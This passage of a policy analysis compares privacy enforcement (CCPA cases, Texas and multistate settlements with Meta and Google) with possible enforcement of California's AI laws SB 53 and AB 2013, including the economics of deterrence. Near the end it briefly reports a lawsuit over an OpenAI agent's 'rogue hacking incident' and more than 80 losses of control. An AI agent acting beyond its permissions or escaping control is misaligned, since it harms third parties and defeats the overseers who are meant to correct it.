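A sweep under SB 53 would be easy because the law covers so few companies. One person could check within days whether each has published a framework and a transparency report for its latest model. AB 2013 is better suited to a sweep because it applies to developers of any size. An office could compare hundreds of training-data summaries with the statute's twelve required items and write to every developer that had left something out.

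### The former right to cure

Until 1 January 2023, the attorney general had to notify a company of an alleged CCPA violation and give it 30 days to cure, or correct, the problem before seeking a penalty. The law firm ZwillGen points out that a company legally violated the act only if it missed that deadline. Notice could also come from outside the state government. In one case, the attorney general's office counted the 30 days from when a consumer group published a report criticizing a company's opt-out link.

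The attorney general's office reported after the first year that 75% of the companies it had notified acted to comply within 30 days, and that the rest were still within the deadline or under investigation, according to Holland & Knight's *California Attorney General Previews Enforcement Strategy* (2021). Of the 27 examples the office published, 18 involved a missing notice or a deficient privacy policy. These problems resemble missing items in a transparency report, and a company can usually fix them in an afternoon.

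This record is better than the single public settlement from those years suggests. Most of the corrections happened out of public view. The office does not generally publish its investigations, according to Reflectiz's *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples*, a copy of the state's page. But the 75% covers only companies that the office caught. A company that expected a warning before any penalty had little reason to comply until it received one.

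When the mandatory cure period ended, CalPrivacy gained discretion over whether to allow time for corrections, as Inside Privacy's *California’s Office of the Attorney General Posts 13 New CCPA Investigations* notes. For example, the agency fined PlayOn even though the company had begun substantial repairs before it knew about the investigation, according to Mondaq's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M For CCPA Opt-Out And Notice Violations*.

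California's attorney general and CalPrivacy together announced one CCPA case in 2022, none in 2023, two in 2024, six in 2025 and at least ten in 2026. Ending the right to cure probably contributed to the increase, as did CalPrivacy starting to enforce the act. Both changes happened in the same year, so it is unclear from the case counts how much each contributed.

SB 53 has no cure period, although industry groups asked for one. A short cure period for missing documents might do little harm, because the public would get the documents sooner than after a lawsuit. A cure period would make no sense for a false statement that people have already relied on, or for an incident that the company should have reported to the state months earlier.

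### Which AI duties resemble these cases

Most of the privacy violations were visible to outsiders on a website or in an app, while much of what the AI laws regulate happens inside companies. This table matches the main duties in the AI laws with the closest privacy cases.

| AI duty | Closest privacy case | Can an outsider detect a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the state (New York and Illinois) | Cybba missed a registration deadline | Yes, if the state publishes the register |
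| Publish a framework, transparency report or training-data summary | Tractor Supply had an outdated privacy policy | Yes |
| Describe a released model truthfully | FedEx denied sharing data that its website shared | Sometimes, by testing the model |
| Describe internal tests truthfully | General Motors denied selling driving data | Rarely |
| Follow one's own framework | General Motors ignored its internal privacy program | Rarely |

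Registration is the easiest duty to enforce. In August 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) announced a $52,400 fine for Cybba, a data broker (a company that sells information about people), for failing to register by the 2025 deadline. The state's Delete Act fines brokers $200 for each day they are late, so the fine covers 262 days. The agency had to show little more than that Cybba was a broker and had missed the deadline. New York and Illinois will be able to handle a missing disclosure statement in much the same way.

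A missing or outdated document is almost as easy to spot. In its order against Tractor Supply, CalPrivacy noted that the retailer had last updated its privacy policy in November 2021, although the CCPA requires a yearly update, according to the legal blog network LexBlog. An attorney general's office could check the date on a frontier AI framework just as easily, though SB 53 has no separate penalty for an overdue yearly review.

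Hunton's *CalPrivacy Fines FedEx $2.975 Million for CCPA Violations Involving Online Tracking* reports that FedEx stated in its privacy notices that it did not sell or share personal information, while trackers on its website were being used for targeted advertising. The statement was false, and outsiders could check it because a tracker either sends data or doesn't. Claims about a released model are harder to test, since a model may refuse a dangerous request 99 times and answer it the next time. The developer would then argue about what its statement had promised.

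Outside testing also lets a regulator check whether a company has fixed a problem. Minnesota's attorney general, who investigated Polaris with CalPrivacy, sent the company a warning letter in November 2025. Polaris replied that it had corrected the faults, but Benesch reports that later tests found more errors. But if an AI developer said it had improved its monitoring of internal agents, an attorney general could not check that claim by visiting a website.

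The General Motors case is the best comparison for a false claim about a safety test. The company stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data, but according to the California Attorney General, it sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers between 2020 and 2024. Customers could not have detected the sales using a browser, because the data passed from one company to another.

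CalPrivacy began asking carmakers about their data practices in 2023. After the New York Times reported in 2024 that carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers, the attorney general and four district attorneys started their own investigation. They found that driving data had been sold, and that General Motors' internal privacy program required the company to tell customers which parties might receive their data. The process took about three years.

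The case is encouraging because the state proved enough about hidden conduct to win its largest CCPA penalty. But the investigators had advantages they may lack in an AI case. The sales lasted four years, the two data brokers had their own records, and some drivers in other states had noticed higher insurance premiums. If an AI company skipped one test, the only evidence might be a few internal emails. Any outside experts who were supposed to run the test would be the nearest equivalent to the brokers, but a company that tested only with its own staff would have no such witnesses.

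None of these cases resembles a failure to report a critical safety incident. California's separate data breach law is a closer match. It requires a company to notify the people affected and, if more than 500 of them are Californians, to send a copy of the notice to the attorney general. A customer who learns of a breach some other way can ask why the company never told her. Under SB 53, companies report incidents to a different agency and do not have to notify anyone harmed, so fewer people could notice a missing report.

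### CalPrivacy and the attorney general compared

CalPrivacy announced its first CCPA fine, against Honda, in March 2025. From then through November 2026, it brought more known cases under the act than the attorney general did, but collected less money.

| March 2025 to November 2026 | Attorney general | CalPrivacy |
|---|---|---|
| Known CCPA cases | 6 | 10 |
| Total penalties | $20.8 million | $9.6 million |
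| Median penalty | $1.7 million | $0.8 million |
| Largest penalty | $12.75 million (General Motors) | $2.975 million (FedEx) |

The attorney general's total includes settlements with Sling TV ($530,000) and the game company Jam City ($1.4 million), both listed by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). CalPrivacy's total includes the clothing brand Todd Snyder ($345,178), reported in InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement*, and Polaris and the retailer Filson, reported in Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy’s Four November Opt-Out Actions (And Minnesota’s First)* (2026). Filson paid $217,987 because it could not afford more. Without General Motors, the attorney general's total would be about $8 million, less than CalPrivacy's.

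CalPrivacy also enforces the registration rules for data brokers. It had brought more than a dozen actions against brokers by August 2026, when it announced a $116,490 fine for LocateSmarter (CalPrivacy, 2026). The company had registered late and had demanded partial Social Security numbers from people who wanted to opt out. An attorney general who also has to staff murder appeals and federal lawsuits might never pursue a case this small.

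Differences in powers and funding help the agency handle small cases. It can fine a company without filing a lawsuit, though the company can challenge the decision in court. It can also write regulations and enforce them. On 6 November 2026, its board voted to start work on clearer rules about how quickly a website must obey an opt-out signal, while its staff were finishing cases about that signal. Voters guaranteed the agency at least $10 million a year for privacy work, so that work does not compete for staff with the attorney general's other duties.

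The agency has also built useful relationships with other regulators. CalPrivacy's *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine for Adding Unnecessary Friction* (2026) lists partnerships with data protection authorities in South Korea, France and the United Kingdom, and the agency's role in starting the Consortium of Privacy Regulators. The Polaris settlements were the first result of a joint investigation by consortium members.

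The attorney general has broader legal tools than CalPrivacy. The office can add claims under the UCL, as it did against General Motors and Lyft, and can bring in district attorneys. It can also ask a judge for an injunction, though CalPrivacy's decisions can impose detailed duties too. One requires FedEx to test its opt-out settings at least every quarter for three years. An AI developer might similarly agree in a settlement to regularly test how it monitors its agents.

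The number of cases is not a fair measure of whether CalPrivacy is better at enforcement than the attorney general. The attorney general wrote the first regulations, won the first settlements and, for two and a half years, had to give companies a chance to cure violations. CalPrivacy started later, with clearer rules and no such obligation, and most of its cases involve similar website faults. The largest case needed both offices, since CalPrivacy was already questioning carmakers when the attorney general and the district attorneys began the investigation that led to the settlement.

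A dedicated AI agency would be most useful where a law covers many companies and violations are easy to see. AB 2013 fits both conditions and has no named enforcer, so the legislature could assign enforcement to CalPrivacy, which already reads privacy policies and tests websites. SB 53 covers only a handful of developers, and the hard cases under it will resemble the General Motors case more than the Cybba case. Another agency could help by reading every document and questioning every developer, but the attorney general would still need lawyers who could spend three years on one company.

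## How Texas and multistate coalitions won large privacy settlements

The record settlement under California's privacy act is the $12.75 million that General Motors paid. Texas won about 110 times as much from Meta in 2024, roughly $1.4 billion, and nearly matched that with a Google settlement a year later. Google had already paid a coalition of 40 states $391.5 million in 2022. These cases resemble enforcement of AI transparency laws in that the states accused each company of hiding or misdescribing what it did with people's data. But the states could threaten to multiply a penalty by the number of people affected, which would be much harder under SB 53.

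| | Texas and Meta | Texas and Google | 40 states and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.4 billion over five years | $1.375 billion | $391.5 million |
| Practice | Face recognition in photos | Location tracking, private browsing and biometric data | Location tracking |
| Laws | Biometric act and Deceptive Trade Practices Act | The same two acts | Each state's consumer protection law |
| Maximum per violation | $25,000 and $10,000 | $25,000 and $10,000 | Varied, from $2,000 in Nebraska to $25,000 in Oregon |
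| Start | Lawsuit, February 2022 | Lawsuits, January and October 2022 | Investigation, 2018 |
| Settlement | July 2024 | In principle May 2025, final October 2025 | November 2022 |
| Who did the legal work | Two private firms with the state's lawyers | A private firm with the state's lawyers | State lawyers, led by Oregon and Nebraska |
| Company's revenue that year | $164.5 billion | $403 billion | $283 billion |
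| Settlement as a share of revenue | 0.85% | 0.34% | 0.14% |
| Time to earn it | 3 days | 30 hours | 12 hours |

The revenue figures for Google are those of its parent company, Alphabet.

### Texas and Meta

Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act requires a business to inform people and get their consent before it records a biometric identifier, such as the geometry of a face. As with SB 53, only the attorney general can enforce it. The legislature passed the act in 2009, but the case against Meta was the first that Texas brought under it, according to Hunton (2024). Because a law that has gone unused for years can still lead to a record settlement, a first year without cases under SB 53 is weak evidence that SB 53 will never matter.

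In 2011, Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, a feature that recognized people in photos and suggested their names. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued the company in February 2022 under the state's biometric act and its general law against deceptive business practices. He alleged that the company had turned the feature on for all Texans without explaining how it worked, and for more than a decade had run face recognition on virtually every face in the photos they uploaded.

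Meta had already announced in November 2021 that it would shut down the tool and delete more than a billion face templates (JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024)). Paxton's announcement of the settlement lists no further changes to Meta's products, so Texas gained mainly money. The two sides reached the agreement through mediation, and a state judge in Harrison County signed it (Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay Record $1.4 Billion to End Texas Biometric Suit* (2024)).

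The law firms Keller Postman and McKool Smith worked on the case with Paxton's office and billed Texas $136 million, or 9.7% of the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025). That is about 60 times what California's governor requested for a year of SB 53 enforcement.

### Texas and Google

Paxton first sued Google in January 2022, accusing it of tracking people's locations without their consent. A few months later he added a claim that Incognito, Chrome's private-browsing mode, did not keep searches as private as users believed. Later that year he filed a separate suit under the biometric act over Google Photos and Google Assistant, alleging violations since at least 2015 (Justia's *Google Settles Texas Privacy Claims for $1.4 Billion*). One settlement resolved all of these claims. The amount for each claim is not public, so outsiders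 cannot tell how much the biometric act added to the total.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright led the litigation for Texas. The firm's contracts, which Bloomberg Law obtained, entitled it to as much as 18% of the net recovery in the biometric case and 27% in the location case. Its maximum share of the $1.375 billion would have been about $248 million if all the money had come from the biometric case, or about $371 million if it had all come from the location case. The contracts also multiplied a partner's usual hourly rate of $945 by four, to $3,780, because the firm would have earned nothing if Texas had lost.

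Texas could have lost its case against Google. In January 2025, a Texas appeals court ruled that Google, a California company, lacked sufficient ties to Texas to be sued there over location and search history. Days later, another appeals court let Google question the state under oath about its allegations. Texas had asked the state supreme court to review both decisions when the two sides settled. New York or Illinois could face the same objection about ties if it sued a developer based in San Francisco. A developer that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers would have a weaker argument than one that only publishes a document they can read.

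This settlement also brought Texas a large payment but little change in conduct. Google said the settlement concerned "product policies we have long since changed". The company had to update its privacy disclosures, but said it had already made or announced those updates.

### The 40-state settlement

The coalition's case began with a 2018 Associated Press report that Google stored people's movements even after they had told it not to. Google's Location History setting was off unless a user turned it on, but a separate setting, Web & App Activity, was on by default and also collected location data. Users who saw that Location History was off could reasonably think that Google wasn't recording their location.

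After a four-year investigation (IAPP, 2022), the states concluded that Google had misled users since at least 2014. Lawyers from Oregon and Nebraska led the negotiations, with help from eight other states. Oregon's attorney general credits two of her own staff with leading the work (Oregon Department of Justice, *Google*, 2022), so no law firm appears to have taken a share of the settlement.

Google agreed to show users more information whenever they changed a location setting, make the key facts about tracking impossible to miss, and create a page explaining what it collects and why. It also agreed to limit how it uses and stores some location data and to make its account controls easier to use (Nebraska Attorney General's *40 Attorneys General Announce Historic Google Settlement over Location Tracking Practices*). These terms are more detailed than anything Texas announced. One explanation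 is that salaried lawyers have no financial reason to prefer money to changes in conduct. Another is that Google had already made many of these changes before it settled with Texas.

The coalition received far less money per resident than Texas. Oregon's share was $14.8 million, or about $3.50 per resident, while Texas received about $44 per resident from Google. But the Texas settlement covered more claims, and suing alone did not always bring in as much. Arizona sued Google over location tracking in 2020 and settled for $85 million in October 2022, according to Courthouse News. That is about $11.50 per resident. California settled separately over location data in 2023 for $93 million, or about $2.40 per resident.

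### Why the companies paid

Texas's biometric act sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation but does not define what counts as one violation. The state could argue that each person whose face Meta recorded was a separate violation. If Meta had recorded the faces of 20 million Texans, a plausible figure in a state of about 30 million, the maximum penalty would have been $500 billion, roughly three times Meta's 2024 revenue.

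No court was likely to order that. But $1.4 billion is only $70 for each of those 20 million people, so Meta would have paid more at trial if the judge had chosen $100 per person, which is 0.4% of the maximum. At the maximum penalty, 56,000 people would be enough to reach $1.4 billion. To pay less at trial, Meta would have had to win outright, persuade the judge to count something other than people, or rely on the judge to choose a very small amount for each person.

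A company's willingness to settle also depends on its chance of losing. If Meta had thought it had an even chance of losing, and that a loss would cost $200 per person, its expected cost of going to trial would have been $2 billion. Settling for $1.4 billion, paid over five years, would have been cheaper. Texas also had reason to compromise, because no court had interpreted the act and the state could have ended up with nothing after years of work.

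Penalties under the deceptive-practices law can be calculated in a similar way, but with a limit of $10,000 each, so a court would have to count 137,500 people for the maximum to match what Google paid Texas. The 40 states could also have asked courts to count users, yet they accepted much less, so a high limit was not enough by itself. Texas had also filed its lawsuits, hired firms that could afford years of litigation, and had no partners that might want to settle early.

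### What made the facts provable

Meta's face recognition was visible to Texas because it put names on people's photos. Meta came close to admitting that it had created more than a billion face templates when it announced that it would delete them. The main dispute was whether the company had obtained proper consent, which the state could investigate using the sign-up screens and notices that users had seen.

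Private lawyers had also brought similar claims against Facebook before Texas did, under an Illinois biometric law that lets individuals sue. A court approved a $650 million settlement of those claims in 2021 (Lathan, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta must cough up a record $1.4 billion*), so Texas knew that the company had been willing to pay a large sum over the same technology. The settings in the Google case were just as easy to examine, because anyone with a phone could turn off Location History, walk across town and look at what appeared in their Google account.

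Private lawsuits might also help an attorney general enforce AB 2013. Authors and artists who sue AI developers for copyright infringement can demand records of training data, and whatever becomes public could show that a developer's summary was false. Private lawsuits are less likely to help with SB 53, because customers would have no obvious reason to sue over a skipped safety test.

### The 2026 cases against Meta

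Three outcomes in 2026 involved larger sums or harder proof than the earlier settlements. In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about the dangers its platforms posed to children. State agents had opened accounts posing as children and documented the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response (WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026)). The state sought about $2.1 billion. The jury chose the maximum of $5,000 per violation but counted fewer violations than the state had, for a total of $375 million (Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026)), which works out to 75,000 violations.

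In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly all the other states up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children and hidden the risks. It will pay $12.7 billion over ten years, and the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms (Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026)). The $12.7 billion comes to $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The case was in the second week of a federal trial, and the settlement still needed the judge's approval.

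The states relied on evidence from inside Meta. A former engineering director testified that internal research had found harmful experiences among young users to be much more common than Meta disclosed. The head of Instagram had promoted a feature called "Take a Break", and an internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it (National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026)). An AI case would need evidence more like this than like a feature anyone can see. But Meta's employees had studied the harm and recorded their findings, while an AI developer that never ran a test would have no results to contradict its public statement.

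The largest award came from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz harvested data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles for political targeting. Hector Balderas, then New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in 2021 instead of joining a coalition (KANW's *New Mexico jury overwhelmingly sides with state* (2026)). In September 2026, jurors found 26 of 29 public statements by the company misleading. On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25.2 billion, about an eighth of its 2025 revenue. Six other states had settled their own Cambridge Analytica cases for a combined $459.2 million as part of the August agreement, according to a Reuters report in Common Dreams' *'Historic Day'*.

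The difference comes almost entirely from how the jury counted. It multiplied the misleading statements by the number of New Mexicans who might have encountered them. On some counts that meant the state's whole population of 2.1 million, including people who did not use Facebook (Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The same verdict would have had very different maximums under other methods:

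| What the court counts | Number | Maximum at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements | 26 | $130,000 |
| New Mexicans whose data the quiz may have exposed | 350,000 | $1.75 billion |
| Facebook users in the state, once each | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
| Statements multiplied by potential audience | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

Mathew set the penalty at $575 per violation (KultureGeek's *Les 25 milliards contre Meta testent les limites du calcul par violation*). He refused to order repayment to consumers because nobody could calculate their losses, and he rejected the state's proposed injunctions as too vague.

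New Mexico may not collect the full $25 billion, because Meta plans to appeal and has good arguments. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, considers the count the weakest part of the award, because the state did not prove that any particular person saw a statement or relied on it to their detriment. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University asked how many times one company can dupe the same person. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law views the award more favorably, noting that its size does not invalidate it when state law allows a penalty for each willful violation (Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). The attorney general estimates that the appeal could take two or three years.

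More than 18 million of the violations in the verdict concerned Facebook's promise, after the scandal broke, to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who had misused data and notify everyone affected (Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*). Mathew found that executives had kept the investigation short of resources, and he called it "willfully ineffective", as quoted in RedState's critical commentary on the case, *Meta Gets a $25 Billion Bill. New Mexico Wanted More* (2026). New Mexico thus proved that a company had publicly promised an internal safety process and had not carried it out properly. An attorney general would have to prove much the same about a broken promise in a frontier AI framework.

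### Counting documents or counting people

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a developer would have to commit 1,400 violations before the maximum penalty matched Texas's $1.4 billion settlement with Meta. A false framework is one document, however many people its claims could endanger. At the rates in the Google contracts, a law firm's 27% share of a $1 million penalty would pay for only 71 hours of a partner's time.

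Washington State obtained a $24.66 million penalty against Facebook by counting each failure to disclose as a separate violation. State law requires companies that run political advertisements to let the public inspect information about who paid for them, what they cost and whom they targeted. The state sued in 2020, and two years later a judge ruled without a trial that Facebook had intentionally broken the law 822 times and imposed the maximum of $30,000 for each violation (Washington Attorney General's *Judge grants AG Ferguson's request for maximum $24.6M penalty*). The penalty was a record for a campaign finance case, but Facebook's parent company, Meta, earned that much in less than two hours.

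In October 2026, a judge paused an order requiring Meta to comply fully with the law, while the company asks the US Supreme Court to review whether the law is constitutional (Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*). If the Supreme Court takes the case, its decision could also affect AI transparency laws, since xAI has made a similar free-speech argument against AB 2013.

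An opposing view is that the penalty limits in the AI laws hardly matter, because an attorney general can sue under general consumer protection law and count each person or statement as a violation. California has already chosen its Unfair Competition Law for the OpenAI lawsuit, and courts have sometimes counted violations under that statute by audience size. New Mexico's verdict also supports this view. Even Meta's proposed maximum of $3.45 billion is 3,450 times SB 53's limit for one violation.

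The argument depends on counting violations per person. If a court counted only statements, New Mexico's law would allow $5,000 for a false claim in a framework, while SB 53 would allow $1 million. Suppose a developer has 500,000 users in New Mexico and falsely claims that outside experts test every model. Counting every user at Mathew's rate of $575 would give a penalty of $287.5 million. If an appeals court required proof that people had read the claim, and the state could find only 2,000 readers, the penalty would fall to $1.15 million, slightly more than SB 53's maximum for one violation.

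An AI case would also be weaker on the facts. Facebook told users that they controlled their own information, which could easily influence whether someone opened an account, but few people choose a chatbot after reading how its developer tests it for biological weapons risks. The state could reply that false assurances about a catastrophic risk matter to everyone, including people who never use the product, and New Mexico's jury accepted a count that included non-users. But a developer would answer that consumer protection law protects people in their dealings with a business, and that nobody bought anything because of its safety framework.

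The conduct terms of Meta's August settlement may be a better model for AI cases than the amount. Meta must give an independent auditor broad access to company information, and the auditor can report directly to the attorneys general. A separate injunction prohibits false or misleading statements about the company's safety features. The National Law Review notes that the states can enforce it without proving another violation of consumer protection law. Similar terms would give an attorney general in California or New York the outside audit that neither state's AI law requires. But Meta accepted them in the middle of a trial, with billions of dollars at stake, and a state that could seek only $1 million from an AI developer would have less leverage.

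## Whether penalties of this size deter

A penalty deters a company if the company expects to lose more by breaking the law than it gains. The economist Gary Becker (1968) developed this idea in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*, which treats lawbreaking as a decision with costs and benefits. In its simplest form, the company obeys the law when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the state catches and penalizes the company, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains from the violation. If a company has a one-in-four chance of paying $1 million, its expected penalty is $250,000. That should deter a violation worth $200,000, but not one worth $300,000.

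A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2000), in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, conclude that the fine for a company that cares only about average results should equal the harm divided by the chance of a penalty. Suppose that skipping a safety test creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 billion. The expected harm is $100,000, so if the chance of a penalty is one half, the right fine is $200,000, well within SB 53's limit. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the right fine is $20 million. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster that precisely, so it is usually easier to estimate what the company saved by skipping the test.

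### The argument against a $1 million limit

The argument that SB 53's limit cannot deter a frontier developer has four premises:

1. A developer will break the act whenever it expects to gain more than it loses.
2. The state will often fail to detect a violation or to prove it.
3. Breaking the act can save a developer much more than $1 million.
4. The developer has nothing to fear except the penalty.

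The developer that promised to have outside experts test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons has revenue of $40 billion a year, or about $769 million a week. The experts are running late, and waiting for them would cost the company 1% of a week's revenue, or $7.7 million. If the chance of a penalty is one half, each violation penalized at the $1 million maximum has an expected cost of $500,000. Waiting would therefore be cheaper than skipping the test only if the company faced at least 16 violations. But it has skipped one test for one model, which a court would probably treat as one or two violations.

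The next table varies the assumptions. The savings in the first and last rows are invented.

| What the company saves by breaking the law | Counts needed if the chance of a penalty is 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000, the cost of writing a report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $7.7 million, or 1% of a week's revenue | 77 | 16 | 9 |
| $77 million, or 10% of a week's revenue | 770 | 154 | 86 |

The table assumes that courts impose the maximum penalty. If the company expected to settle for half of that, it would have to face 31 counts in the original example instead of 16. But the $7.7 million is lost revenue, not profit. If serving the extra customers would have used up half the money, the gain is only $3.8 million and eight counts are enough. Some of the sales would have come a week later anyway. However, a delay could cost far more than 1% of a week's revenue if a rival released a better model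 first and kept the customers.

Better detection would not make up for the penalty limit in this example. Even if the state caught and penalized every violation, it would still take eight counts to deter the company. Hiring more experts would therefore help an attorney general deter violations that are cheap to avoid, but probably few that are expensive to avoid.

### Why the duty matters more than the limit

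The calculation is very different for a missing document. A transparency report takes some staff time, but much of its content already exists because developers commonly issue system cards. Anyone can see that a report is missing, so the chance of a penalty could be high if the attorney general's office checked. If a report cost $50,000 to produce, a single maximum penalty would deter a developer from skipping it even if the chance of that penalty were only a little above 5%.

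The laws also require little that is new. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. A company that already does most of what a law requires has little to gain by breaking it.

This is encouraging if the main purpose of SB 53 is to inform later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing the act, describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what to require. A small penalty could be enough to make companies publish that evidence. It would be much less effective at deterring them from publishing false evidence, because a false claim about an internal test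 may save millions of dollars and is hard to detect.

A company can write an incident report in a day, but the report may lead to an investigation, and a lawsuit could cost the company tens of millions of dollars. California is already using OpenAI's own published findings against it in court. If a developer thought that reporting an incident carried a 10% chance of a $50 million loss, staying silent would save it $5 million on average. A single $1 million penalty could not outweigh that, even if it were certain. SB 53 reduces the risk of reporting somewhat by keeping the reports out of public records. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will still need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

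The simple formula leaves out that a company can change a promise in its framework, as the act allows. Suppose changing the promise would cost the developer in the example $200,000 in paperwork and criticism. Breaking it instead would save only that $200,000, so a single count with an even chance of a penalty would be enough to deter the company. It would then change the promise, which would keep the framework accurate but leave the model untested.

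In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found that 75% of the changes he traced in developers' safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. He collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For 64% of the material changes, someone reading the developer's own account of the revision would not learn both that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Developers failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

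These figures do not measure violations of SB 53. Zhu's collection includes revisions from before the act took effect, and the act requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks but not to list every commitment that changed. The coding also needs independent confirmation. Claude models did the first pass, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the twelve developers. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no second person coded them independently. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that a developer would break a burdensome promise when it could quietly rewrite it.

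Zhu recommends requiring developers to list each change. A company could still drop its promises, but the list would help an attorney general more than a larger fine would, because the office could see at once which promises the company had dropped and when.

### Whether developers think this way

The first premise of the argument assumes that a developer calculates whether to comply. Research on fines gives some support to the fear that developers will treat a small penalty as a price. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty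 about keeping the teachers waiting, but once there was a fine, they felt they were paying for the extra time.

Something similar could happen at an AI company. An engineer who thinks of outside testing as a matter of conscience may argue hard for a delay. If the legal department tells her that skipping the test costs at most $1 million, the argument becomes a question of money and she may lose it. The comparison is limited, though, because the parents paid a small charge in private, while a developer would have to defend a public lawsuit accusing it of breaking a safety law. The parents also had no lawyers advising them to obey the rules.

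The people who make decisions at a large company may have different incentives from the company itself. A manager's bonus may depend on releasing a model on schedule, while the company would pay any penalty years later, when she may work somewhere else. A penalty that seems large enough to deter the company could therefore have little effect on her. Conversely, a compliance officer who would be blamed for any violation may insist on following the framework even when breaking it would be profitable for the company.

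The first year's record does not show whether penalties of this size deter violations. Nobody seems to have published a full study of compliance with SB 53, and the state's first anonymized reports are not due until January 2027. The limited evidence suggests that large developers publish the required documents, but it does not show whether they keep the promises in them.

Anthropic's compliance closely follows the wording of the act. Zhu reports that its Frontier Compliance Framework lists changes across four versions from December 2025 to July 2026, and that the company promises a justification within 30 days of a material update. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website portal, so outsiders cannot check the listed changes. An attorney general who suspected a breach in March 2026 would have to ask Anthropic for the version then in force.

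The main evidence on whether companies keep their promises is the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI, which OpenAI disputes. If a company broke its own rules within months of writing them, that would be strong evidence that the penalty is too weak. It could also mean that staff had not read the rules closely, in which case a larger fine might help by getting them to do so.

The most likely penalty for breaking AB 2013 is $2,500 per violation, under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI and Anthropic still posted summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, but xAI sued. On 5 March 2026, US District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had made general claims about the industry instead of showing what was distinctive about its own datasets. He did not rule on whether the law is constitutional.

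Two large developers complied with a publication duty when the likely penalty was tiny. This suggests that small penalties are enough to get documents published, although it does not show that the summaries they published are complete or true. Companies also seem to differ. A developer that believes disclosure would reveal valuable secrets may spend more on fighting the law than any penalty would cost it.

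### What else a developer could lose

The weakest premise is that a developer has only the penalty to fear. A violation can also lead to a court order, the loss of profits, damaging disclosures and trouble with investors, customers or other states. None of these consequences is certain, and SB 53 itself provides for few of them.

An injunction can cost much more than a fine. Delaying a release by one week under a court order would cost the developer in the example $7.7 million, almost eight times the maximum penalty for one violation. California's lawsuit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). But the Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI has already promised more isolated test environments and stronger controls on its agents. If it keeps that promise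 before a court rules, an order would add little cost, though it would make the changes harder to reverse. A company that expects a lawsuit to take three years may also decide that an order would come too late to affect the model it wants to release now.

Disgorgement, in which a court takes away what a company gained from a violation, makes the size of the gain matter less. It still cannot deter by itself unless the company is sure to be caught. With a one-half chance of losing a $7.7 million gain, the company would keep half of it on average. Making compliance more profitable than the violation would then take eight maximum penalties in addition to disgorgement, compared with 16 without it. The state would also have to show how much of the company's profit came from skipping a test, which nobody has yet done in an AI case.

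Discovery in a lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails and test results that customers, journalists and other plaintiffs would like to see. California's investigation has already produced one such disclosure, the count of more than 80 losses of control. Johnson reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If that is right, OpenAI considers the information worth protecting, which suggests that it fears discovery more than the penalty. However, courts can keep documents confidential, and most cases settle before trial. Fear of discovery may also teach staff to write less down, which would make it harder for investigators to prove anything.

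Studies of other kinds of misconduct conflict on whether investors punish companies beyond the legal penalties. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misreporting their finances, and found that damage to their reputations cost them more than seven times as much as all their legal penalties combined. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so the loss from damaged reputation was negligible.

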